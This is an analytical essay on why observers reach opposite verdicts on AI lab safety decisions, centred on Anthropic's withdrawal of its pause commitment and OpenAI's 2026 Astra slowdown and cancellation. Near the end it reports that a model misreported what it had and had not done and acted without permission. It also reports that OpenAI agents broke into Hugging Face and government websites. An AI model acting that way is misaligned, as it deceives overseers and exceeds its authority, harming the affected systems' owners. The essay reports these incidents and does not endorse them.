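# Why observers of AI lab safety decisions draw opposite conclusions from identical events

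## Safety commitments, belief updating and the two explanations

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents setting out how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Anthropic published the first of these, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It included a pause commitment, a pledge to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fell behind capabilities. Anthropic removed this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

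Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The researcher who posts as davidad approved, arguing that an international agreement to slow AI down was no longer plausible and that, without one, a company that keeps racing does more for most people now alive than one that stops. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, took the same news as proof that he had been right to call the policy empty.

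Neither man disputed what Anthropic had done. Disagreements like theirs tend to follow a safety retreat, meaning a company's decision to weaken, make conditional or withdraw a published safety commitment. Informed people may reason soundly about the same event but reach opposite conclusions because they start from different beliefs about how the world works, or some of them may be distorting the evidence to fit their views.

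### What the companies promise

The general name for such a document is a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The companies differ in vocabulary and strictness, but most name the harms they fear, such as help with biological weapons, and set a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous without further protection.

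In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a given capability threshold, specific risk mitigations must be in place, and that it will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief could strip out its refusals. Until the developer can meet both conditions, it must neither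 release nor store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

Karnofsky recommended the format as a compromise between people who disagree about how near the danger is. Those who expect the capability soon can expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it very distant or impossible can expect the company to do little beyond running some tests. Both can support the commitment without settling their disagreement, which resurfaces when a model gets close to the threshold and delay starts to have drawbacks.

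METR found that nine of the twelve documents set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for updates to the document. A company can change its framework because it wrote it, mostly of its own accord. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, agreed to publish frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. The agreement was voluntary, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty had still not published anything.

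Legislators have since imposed light requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore requires a company to follow its current framework but lets the company change it. In the European Union, signatories of the code of practice for general-purpose AI must attach a changelog to each update and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026).

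Companies use this freedom. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Zhu compared successive frameworks from seven companies, commitment by commitment, and classed 75% of the material changes to existing commitments as weakenings, removals or transfers to another document. That figure excludes 173 commitments the companies added, and it doesn't show whether any particular weakening was sensible. Language models did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the texts independently of Zhu.

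One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) argued that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition if they can change the commitment at any time. The post itself describes a weaker mechanism that never needed binding pledges. A company that has publicly linked a standard to safe development would be embarrassed to fall short of it, and will work hard to avoid that. In a sense, people who took the policy for a binding promise saw a different event in February 2026 from people who took it for a published target.

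Loose wording also leaves room for dispute. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, and that no standardised external audits exist. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still criticised "weak teeth". Outsiders usually have to infer what a revision reveals about a company.

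### How evidence should move a belief

The standard account of such inferences is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives the confidence a person should have in a claim after learning something new. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence. Dividing it by the probability that the claim is false turns it into odds, so 75% becomes 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior is the person's belief after taking the evidence into account.

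Suppose a damp patch appears on a ceiling, and the only possible causes are a leaking pipe upstairs and a leaking roof. The owner thinks there is a 60% chance that it's the pipe, or odds of 3 to 2. Then the patch spreads during a week without rain. She estimates that this would happen 40% of the time with a leaking pipe and 10% of the time with a leaking roof, from water already trapped under the tiles. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises her odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Her brother had thought there was only a 20% chance that it was the pipe, or odds of 1 to 4. The same likelihood ratio makes his odds even, or 50%.

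The owner and her brother both had to become more confident in the pipe explanation. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) explain in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that confidence rises when the likelihood ratio is above 1, falls when it is below 1, and stays the same when it is exactly 1. The prior affects how confident a person ends up, but not the direction of the change. Shared evidence also leaves the starting disagreement in place. The owner's odds were six times her brother's before the dry week, and they still are after it.

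Now suppose the brother believes that the people upstairs had turned off their water and gone away. A leaking pipe would then have run dry, so he takes a spreading patch as evidence against the pipe. If he thinks such a patch is half as probable with a leaking pipe as with a leaking roof, his likelihood ratio is 1/2, and he drops from 20% to 11% while his sister climbs from 60% to 86%. This is belief polarization, in which two people with opposed views each become more confident after seeing the same evidence. The brother's belief about the water is an auxiliary assumption, meaning a belief other than the one in dispute that determines whether an event counts for or against a hypothesis. Philosophers including Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine have long argued that people rarely test a hypothesis without relying on such assumptions.

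A safety retreat can divide observers in the same way. Suppose a company withdraws a commitment to pause, and two observers are judging whether its leaders put safety ahead of growth. One thinks a lone pause would reduce the danger, so she expects leaders who prioritize safety to keep the commitment and thinks less of these leaders for withdrawing it. The other thinks a lone pause would only give the lead to less careful rivals, so he expects leaders who prioritize safety to drop the commitment and may think slightly better of these leaders for doing so.

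### What "opposite conclusions" can mean

Commentators who say that people drew opposite conclusions from an event may have any of four things in mind, and they seldom specify which.

People who say that observers drew opposite conclusions often mean only that the observers ended up with different opinions. Bayes' rule allows for this, since people who start far apart and learn the same thing usually stay apart. Yudkowsky's verdict may be an example. He said he had never given the policy "the faintest, tiniest credence", so he had little to learn from its revision. He asked other people to stop being surprised in the same direction every time, which informally resembles the martingale property (the rule that a Bayesian's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs that person expects to hold after the evidence arrives).

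A stronger claim is that the observers moved in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues call this contrary updating. For two people A and B, a claim H and evidence D, it occurs when

[P_A(H | D) − P_A(H)] × [P_B(H | D) − P_B(H)] < 0

so that one bracket is a rise in confidence and the other a fall. Belief polarization is one form of it; two people whose beliefs cross the gap towards each other also satisfy the formula. To establish any of this for a real event, a researcher needs each person's belief before the event as well as after. Public commentary mostly supplies the "after".

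People can also agree on the facts and reach different moral verdicts. A commentator who writes as 1a3orn noticed that critics of Anthropic's revision tended to talk about duties and broken promises, while its defenders tended to talk about consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that both were right. He said that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should abandon it, but also that Anthropic had broken promises and people should hold it to account for that. Likelihood ratios can't settle how much weight each half of his answer deserves, because Bayes' rule applies to beliefs about facts, not to judgments about how wrong it is to break a promise.

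Public statements also may not match private beliefs. An employee may defend a decision out of loyalty, and a campaigner may sound more shocked than she is. One participant in the LessWrong discussion was astonished that people could write at such length about the revision without mentioning the financial interests of those behind it. Money may well distort what people believe, but it may distort only what they are willing to say, and a reader of their posts can hardly tell which.

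A simple Bayesian account assumes that everyone agrees how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. People who agree on this share a likelihood ratio and must update in the same direction, so only movement in opposite directions is a puzzle for the account. Distrust of the source does not explain such movement. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) sets out a model in which a person's new estimate lies between the old estimate and the incoming information, and a source with little credibility gets little weight. A deep sceptic will therefore hardly move, but any movement will still be towards the information. Movement away from it requires either a difference in auxiliary assumptions, as with the brother and the water, or a departure from Bayesian reasoning.

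### Two explanations

One explanation is that observers of AI companies are reasoning properly from different priors and auxiliary assumptions. Their arguments often depend on such assumptions. davidad argues that voluntary restraint made sense in 2024 as a first step towards an international agreement, but stopped making sense when the agreement became implausible. Karnofsky doubts that a pause by one company would rouse the rest of the world, because the evidence of danger is likely to stay ambiguous for a long time and the company would seem to be crying wolf. Someone who rejects those premises can reason just as carefully and reach the opposite conclusion. This explanation doesn't show that anyone's premises are true, and it is also unconvincing if people adopt a convenient assumption only after the event to defend an opinion they already had.

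The rival account is motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion distorts how a person judges the evidence. Druckman and McGrath contrast this "directional" motive with an accuracy motive, the aim of getting the answer right, and describe several ways it can work. A person may seek out congenial sources, or judge evidence as stronger when it fits her existing view (biased assimilation). She may also argue against unwelcome evidence so energetically that she ends up surer than before, in which case her belief moves in the wrong direction without any auxiliary assumption. Observers of AI companies have many reasons to prefer one conclusion over another. Employees have salaries, shares and years of work at stake, and a critic who predicted that a pledge would fail looks wiser when it does.

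The two processes can look the same from outside. Druckman and McGrath imagine a climate sceptic who dismisses a scientific report and accepts an article about the "great climate hoax". He may be protecting his opinion. He may also be trying to get the answer right while distrusting scientists and trusting the newspaper, in which case he is mistaken but not motivated in the relevant sense. Either way, he ends up with the same belief. If he wants accuracy, good evidence from a source he trusts could change his mind, but if he wants to remain a sceptic, his motive would have to change first.

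Both accounts can be true of the same person. An Anthropic employee may have believed for years, on reasonable grounds, that pausing alone would achieve little, and may also have questioned that belief less because her employer's plans depended on it. Given that belief, her response to the new policy could follow Bayes' rule exactly. What she wanted to be true would have affected her reasoning earlier, when she judged which assumptions were worth questioning. Similarly, a critic may have sound reasons to expect companies to break their word and still be too quick to call something a breach.

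## How observers read Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Whether Anthropic broke its promise in February 2026 depends partly on what it had written, and it had already loosened the relevant passages once.

### The wording from 2023 to 2026

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Higher levels required stricter safeguards. The company committed to pause scaling, or to hold back new models, if its scaling outpaced its "ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level. It used "scaling" to mean making models generally more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could support a pause.

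Anthropic left itself little room to justify looser restrictions by pointing to competitors. It could move a model to a lower level if defences improved or if the dangerous information became easy to find elsewhere, but in a footnote it ruled out counting other companies' language models. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it said, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an "extreme emergency" in which, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments. It expected most other updates to be "incremental". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said that it was "unilaterally adopting" the protocols and called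 the pause commitment perhaps their most notable aspect.

The second version, of October 2024, gave competitors a larger role. By May 2025 (version 2.2), Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place. But a footnote to section 7.1.7, on changes to the policy, allowed for an exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small and the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that this footnote made all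 of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

Version 3.0 dropped the general pause commitment. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in TIME. In the introduction, Anthropic said the old policy had obliged it to make its own models acceptably safe "without regard to" what other leading developers did. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2024 footnote and nearly amounts to conceding the critics' account of the old policy. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it added that this situation had not yet arisen.

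The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections, which include software that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model is now only a recommendation, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. To compensate, it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including the riskier ones it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted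 it significantly. At the time, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause in an appendix. It will delay development and release if it is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals were lax, but now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

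None of the revisions up to July 2026 restored the old commitment. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, and it kept this wording in version 3.4. Anthropic said in its public log of updates that it had always been free to do so and was only making this clearer, but being free to pause does not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that AI tools that merely keep progress from slowing down would not count as the "dramatic acceleration" that makes a model highly capable. This matters because the remaining promises to delay apply only to highly capable models.

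### Two lessons from weak political will

Of all the people who responded, Karnofsky and Habryka came closest to drawing opposite conclusions from an observation they both accept, that governments have shown little willingness to slow AI down. Karnofsky led the rewrite, and Habryka had favoured a different strategy since 2023.

Habryka says that about three years earlier, some people worried about catastrophic AI risk, himself included, wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and to seek direct limits on the computing power a company could use for training. Others thought it was too early to ask for a slowdown and preferred conditional commitments. Under their plan, organizations such as METR and Apollo, which test models, would develop the tests for the "ifs", while people working with companies and governments would develop the "thens". Habryka estimates that around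 60% of the field's talent and funding went into this plan. He concludes that politicians had substantially less appetite for conditional rules than for direct ones, which need no elaborate testing, and this implies that the field put its effort in the wrong place.

Karnofsky granted that some of the founding hopes behind the policies "look untenable now". But the same weakness felt to him like "an even bigger update away from 'pause now' movements". He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs, only in making companies report large ones. His reasoning seems to be that a politician who won't agree to slow AI down if tests show danger is unlikely to agree to slow it down now.

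Habryka replied that he wasn't claiming enormous political support. He had never expected much, and the current level was close to his median guess in 2023, perhaps a bit above. He also didn't think a short pause in the past few years would have achieved much on its own. He would have supported one mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely, and he would have put the ideal stopping point at roughly the capabilities he expects in early 2027.

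Different expectations may therefore explain part of the gap. Karnofsky recalled that the policies appeared when prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak, and that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. If he was hoping for strong political will and Habryka was expecting little, the same weak result would reasonably have disappointed Karnofsky more. However, both men described their 2023 expectations only after they knew the outcome.

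They also disagree about facts, and unclear terms make these disagreements harder to resolve. Karnofsky said that he didn't know what Habryka meant by "direct risk regulation". Another commenter questioned Karnofsky's claim that no government had come close to requiring pauses, and asked how such a requirement would differ from the European code of practice, under which signatories may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. In a side dispute about METR's staff, the two sides counted different things. Someone from METR said that only two or three employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining, and a critic replied with the names of fourteen people who had long been part of the field.

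With agreed definitions, a researcher could settle some of this by counting bills, votes and polls. But those counts can't answer the larger question of what would have happened if the money and talent had gone to campaigns for direct limits. Political will would be weak if such campaigns were hopeless, but also if hardly anyone with influence had tried them. I.M.J. McInnis, another participant, argued when discussing Anthropic that political will depends partly on what the leading companies tell the public. He wanted Amodei to say loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. If McInnis is right, a leading company can't treat weak political will purely as an outside constraint, because the company helped cause it.

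### What Anthropic had promised

Karnofsky and Habryka also remember the old policy differently. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Semafor quoted a board member who used the same image to describe what the new system avoids. Habryka also said some employees had told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. The commenter aysja argued that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure itself. Because people had made career decisions on that understanding, aysja wrote, it was misleading to describe the change as the natural growth of a "living document".

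Karnofsky rejected this charge. He said that other large projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed that only the details of this one could change. He had wanted the policies to push companies to work faster on safeguards, to test rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. A substantial voluntary pause had not been a core goal. He wished that the original text "had not given as big an impression" of unilateral commitment, but he was surprised at how few critics could say exactly who had promised what, and who had relied on it. Habryka exempted Karnofsky from the charge and said that Karnofsky's statements had been consistent over time.

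Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, probably gives the most helpful account. In remarks collected by Mowshowitz, Thomas said that much of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than he now thinks made sense. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself in that. He also said that the early versions contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through", and that nobody inside the company had settled what "commitment" meant. He thinks critics take their favourite piece of evidence, an old online exchange with his colleague Evan Hubinger, out of context.

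This part of the dispute is mostly factual, and the documents settle much of it. In 2023 Anthropic committed in writing to pause and declined to use competitors as an excuse for not doing so. It reserved the right to amend the policy but told readers to expect small amendments. Anyone who took the 2023 text as a serious promise read it correctly. By late 2024, a footnote gave careful readers notice of a large exception, although a narrower one than the company later adopted. It let Anthropic relax its safeguards only if a rival with inadequate safeguards was at or near the threshold. As Mowshowitz pointed out, Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first. The appendix forbids this only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else. What employees said in private is harder to establish because the evidence so far consists of Habryka's testimony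 and a few similar accounts.

### What the change shows about the company

Anthropic's leaders presented the revision as a response to circumstances. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, endorsed the opening of davidad's post on why voluntary slowdowns no longer made sense. Bowman said that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now, and was trying to work out which firm commitments had the most leverage. Habryka replied that nobody can learn this by making "firm commitments" and then revising them, because commitments aren't firm if the company is experimenting with them.

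Mowshowitz took the revision as a reason to discount Anthropic's future promises. He still expects the company to do better than its rivals, but because its leaders choose to, not because anything binds them. He places more hope in a stand a company takes now, such as Anthropic's in its confrontation with the Department of War, than in one it says it will take later. Ruben Bloom saw the revision as part of a pattern. He said Anthropic employees told him in 2022 to worry less because the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When the company abandoned that idea, they pointed to the scaling policy instead, and now that had collapsed too.

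If the old policy really was unworkable, Anthropic's leaders would have dropped it whether they cared mainly about safety or mainly about growth, so the withdrawal alone is weak evidence of their motives. It is stronger evidence about the reliability of the company's commitments, which is the conclusion Mowshowitz drew. The way Anthropic withdrew may reveal more about motive. Anthropic said in its announcement that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company that wanted only to avoid criticism might well have chosen that quieter option.

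The timing, though, supports two readings. Thomas recalled that staff could see early discussion of the change in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it that February. Defenders can see a long deliberation that began well before the company faced a forced pause, while critics can conclude that Anthropic let outsiders rely on the old promise for a year while preparing to withdraw it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, asked when the company had decided that its commitments were not firm. He alleged that staff had meanwhile used them to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but said there was no single moment of decision.

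Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with capabilities. He saw this mainly as further evidence that society is unprepared for a catastrophe, a view compatible with almost any opinion of Anthropic's leaders. He liked the emphasis on public risk reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

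### Whether pausing alone would reduce the danger

The defence of the revision depends heavily on the claim that a company that pauses alone achieves little or does harm. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next major capability thresholds within two years. Most people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point, and he saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. He argued that such a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also compared the situation to a contest in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw, while a competitor that has dropped out has little left to offer.

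Karnofsky added that the old rule was already distorting judgement inside the company, because the consequences of concluding that a model had crossed a threshold would be so drastic that staff had a strong incentive to conclude otherwise. He thinks some circumstances would justify a company pausing alone, and he has a private document about them, but he doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a sound commitment.

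Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, but they see a drawback that Karnofsky plays down. They argue that by pausing, Anthropic would have shown credibly that it took the risks seriously, and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a report that justifies release would not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic's example. Another commenter questioned the division of developers into cautious and incautious ones, because it is hard to see why a company that moves as fast as a reckless competitor to keep up should still be called cautious.

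This disagreement rests on different auxiliary assumptions about how catastrophe might be avoided. Karnofsky thinks that modest safety improvements lower the risk a little, and he values the new reports and goals accordingly. He says he does not picture a world where disaster is nearly certain unless safety measures improve dramatically. Someone who thinks only drastic measures would work will see the same reports as nearly worthless and put more value on even a small chance of a general halt. The claims about lone pauses are predictions of how rivals and governments would behave, and none of the people quoted here pointed to a case in which a leading AI company had tried such a pause.

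### Whether the promise still counted

The two sides agree more about the decision than their tone suggests. Habryka, who called the old policy unworkable, wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause. But he thinks stopping because of the old policy would be a mistake, since it would look as though the company had accidentally sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold others back. Mowshowitz reported that essentially no one, even among the harshest critics, wanted Anthropic to pause senselessly just because it had said it would. He thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to break the rule.

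The remaining disagreement is a moral one about what a company owes when it breaks a promise for good reasons. Karnofsky wants people to judge the changes on their merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. Mowshowitz and Habryka think the company should be penalized even if the new policy is better. Thomas stands somewhere between them. He considers version 3.0 an improvement, but reading the drafts he felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version, with its crisp thresholds and concrete consequences.

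Williams and Freund compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and actually paused, which by its own reasoning meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the footnote, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the commitment openly and offer something in exchange. Their comparison concerns which policy is best from now on, so a critic could accept all of it and still hold Anthropic to account for the original promise.

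The moral question is partly about effects. If a company can break a promise without consequences, others have less reason to trust its next one, and rivals or governments will find it harder to make agreements with it. This is why Mowshowitz objected when Thomas said Anthropic was "committed" to new kinds of risk reporting. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy" as a compromise, but Mowshowitz insisted on "intending".

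### Who was speaking

Several of these people had money or reputation at stake. Karnofsky, Kaplan, Thomas and Bowman work for Anthropic. One commenter wrote that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when the company went public, and that Karnofsky did too, through his wife. Habryka estimated that the senior employees who had vouched for the old policy were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. The critics more often had their reputations at stake. Habryka had backed the rival strategy in 2023 and Yudkowsky had always called the policy empty, so its failure made both men look right. Painter's employer had helped Karnofsky develop the idea.

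Such interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they make statements that go against the speaker's own interest more valuable as evidence. Thomas gained nothing obvious by saying that he and his colleagues had oversold the policy, and neither did Habryka by granting that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Another participant in the discussion rejected significant parts of Habryka's argument but told him that his perspective on these policies had "aged better than mine" and promised to write about the error.

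Informed people's opinions probably vary less than Mowshowitz's collection of posts suggests. People who felt mildly about the revision, or whose opinion of Anthropic did not change, had little reason to post, and Mowshowitz then chose which posts to reproduce.

No one measured how confident these people were before 24 February, so Karnofsky's and Habryka's views may have diverged since then or may have been far apart all along. A few people said their own views had changed. A reader of Mowshowitz's article reported having entirely given up taking Anthropic's statements at face value. Williams and Freund said their first reaction was "rather negative" but became more positive as they studied the update, particularly because they saw value in the roadmap and the risk reports. Both accounts were given after the event. Mowshowitz did make one of his expectations checkable by saying he will publicly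 admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever undertakes a long pause that seriously harms its own interests.

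## How observers read decisions to withhold or delay a model

A person who already thinks badly of AI companies will think badly of a safety retreat, whether or not she learned anything from it. Her reaction to a cautious decision shows more about whether her opinion follows the evidence. If it does, it should improve at least slightly when a company gives something up for safety. If she finds a bad motive there too, she may be right, or she may hold an opinion that no decision could change. OpenAI and Anthropic both made decisions in 2026 that allow this comparison.

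### Cheap and costly acts

An act is evidence of a company's priorities only if a company with other priorities would have been less likely to do it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders put safety ahead of growth, and the company issues a statement about taking the risks seriously. She would expect this from 90% of safety-minded leaders and 80% of growth-minded ones, because a statement costs almost nothing. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so her confidence rises to 53%. Suppose instead that the company withholds a finished model that customers were waiting to pay for. She might expect this from 60% of safety-minded leaders and 15% of growth-minded ones. The ratio is then 4, and her confidence rises from 50% to 80%.

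These figures are only illustrative, and a large expense doesn't always produce a large ratio. Leaders focused on growth will also hold back a model that is too faulty to sell, so the lost sales are little evidence of motive. A sacrifice is also weaker evidence when outsiders have only the company's word that it happened.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This followed its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards while a critical model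 is still in development, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI therefore kept a written commitment after it had become inconvenient, six months after Anthropic had withdrawn one.

OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring systems needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no financial figure, and outsiders can't easily check how long a company suspends training.

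The delay to the product was short. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI limited the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. It also had reasons to tighten security that had little to do with conscience. Its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and leaders focused on growth would also want to prevent a second break-in.

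### The cancelled release of September 2026

OpenAI's next decision was easier for outsiders to see. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had hoped to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

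AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described OpenAI's decision as a cancellation, while Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), described it as a delay. Both descriptions have some basis, because OpenAI dropped this version but said it would build later ones on the same base model. The distinction affects how much the decision cost OpenAI, since a company loses less by postponing a product than by writing it off.

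The next day, Jasper Jackson wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that the decision suggested OpenAI was taking its duty to limit harm seriously, and that the company deserved "a fair bit of credit". He expected others to say that OpenAI was only trying to excite investors and the public. He accepted that executives' hyperbole had made their products seem more powerful, but answered that many people in the field sincerely believe in the dangers and that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The second answer is stronger, because a company trying to excite investors would have little reason to frighten them. But the report he linked to was about Asian chip stocks, which only indirectly reflect how OpenAI's own investors felt.

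Jackson did not name anyone who held the cynical view. The software developer Manton Reece came fairly close to it in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (2026). He presumed that OpenAI had arranged the Wall Street Journal's exclusive to prepare people for the model's absence, because the article quoted the company and appeared on the eve of DevDay, its developer conference. He did not say that the safety problems were invented. A company can have a real reason for a decision and still choose when to announce it, so evidence that it managed the announcement hardly counts against the decision itself.

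A more serious objection is that the model may simply have been a bad product. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work and uses services they never approved, so a company interested only in revenue might have held it back too. OpenAI was also under political pressure. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. An embarrassing failure would have been especially damaging then.

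No one has published an estimate of what the decision cost. Jackson mentioned users who promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and the awkwardness of losing a flagship just before DevDay. But OpenAI released the weaker GPT-6.1 Sol as normal, according to *OpenAI si ne upa izdati GPT-6.1 Astra* in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, and by November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI therefore seems to have lost some customers and a month or two of sales of its best model, which is a real but modest cost in a market where the lead changes often. The decision is moderate evidence that the company will act on bad test results, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a long pause.

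### Four experts on the same announcement

The Science Media Centre, a British organization that supplies journalists with scientists' comments, asked researchers about OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout. Three of the replies in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* show that people can agree about a decision but disagree about what should follow. Fazl Barez of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield also welcomed the news but called it one small step. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said OpenAI was right and found it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail.

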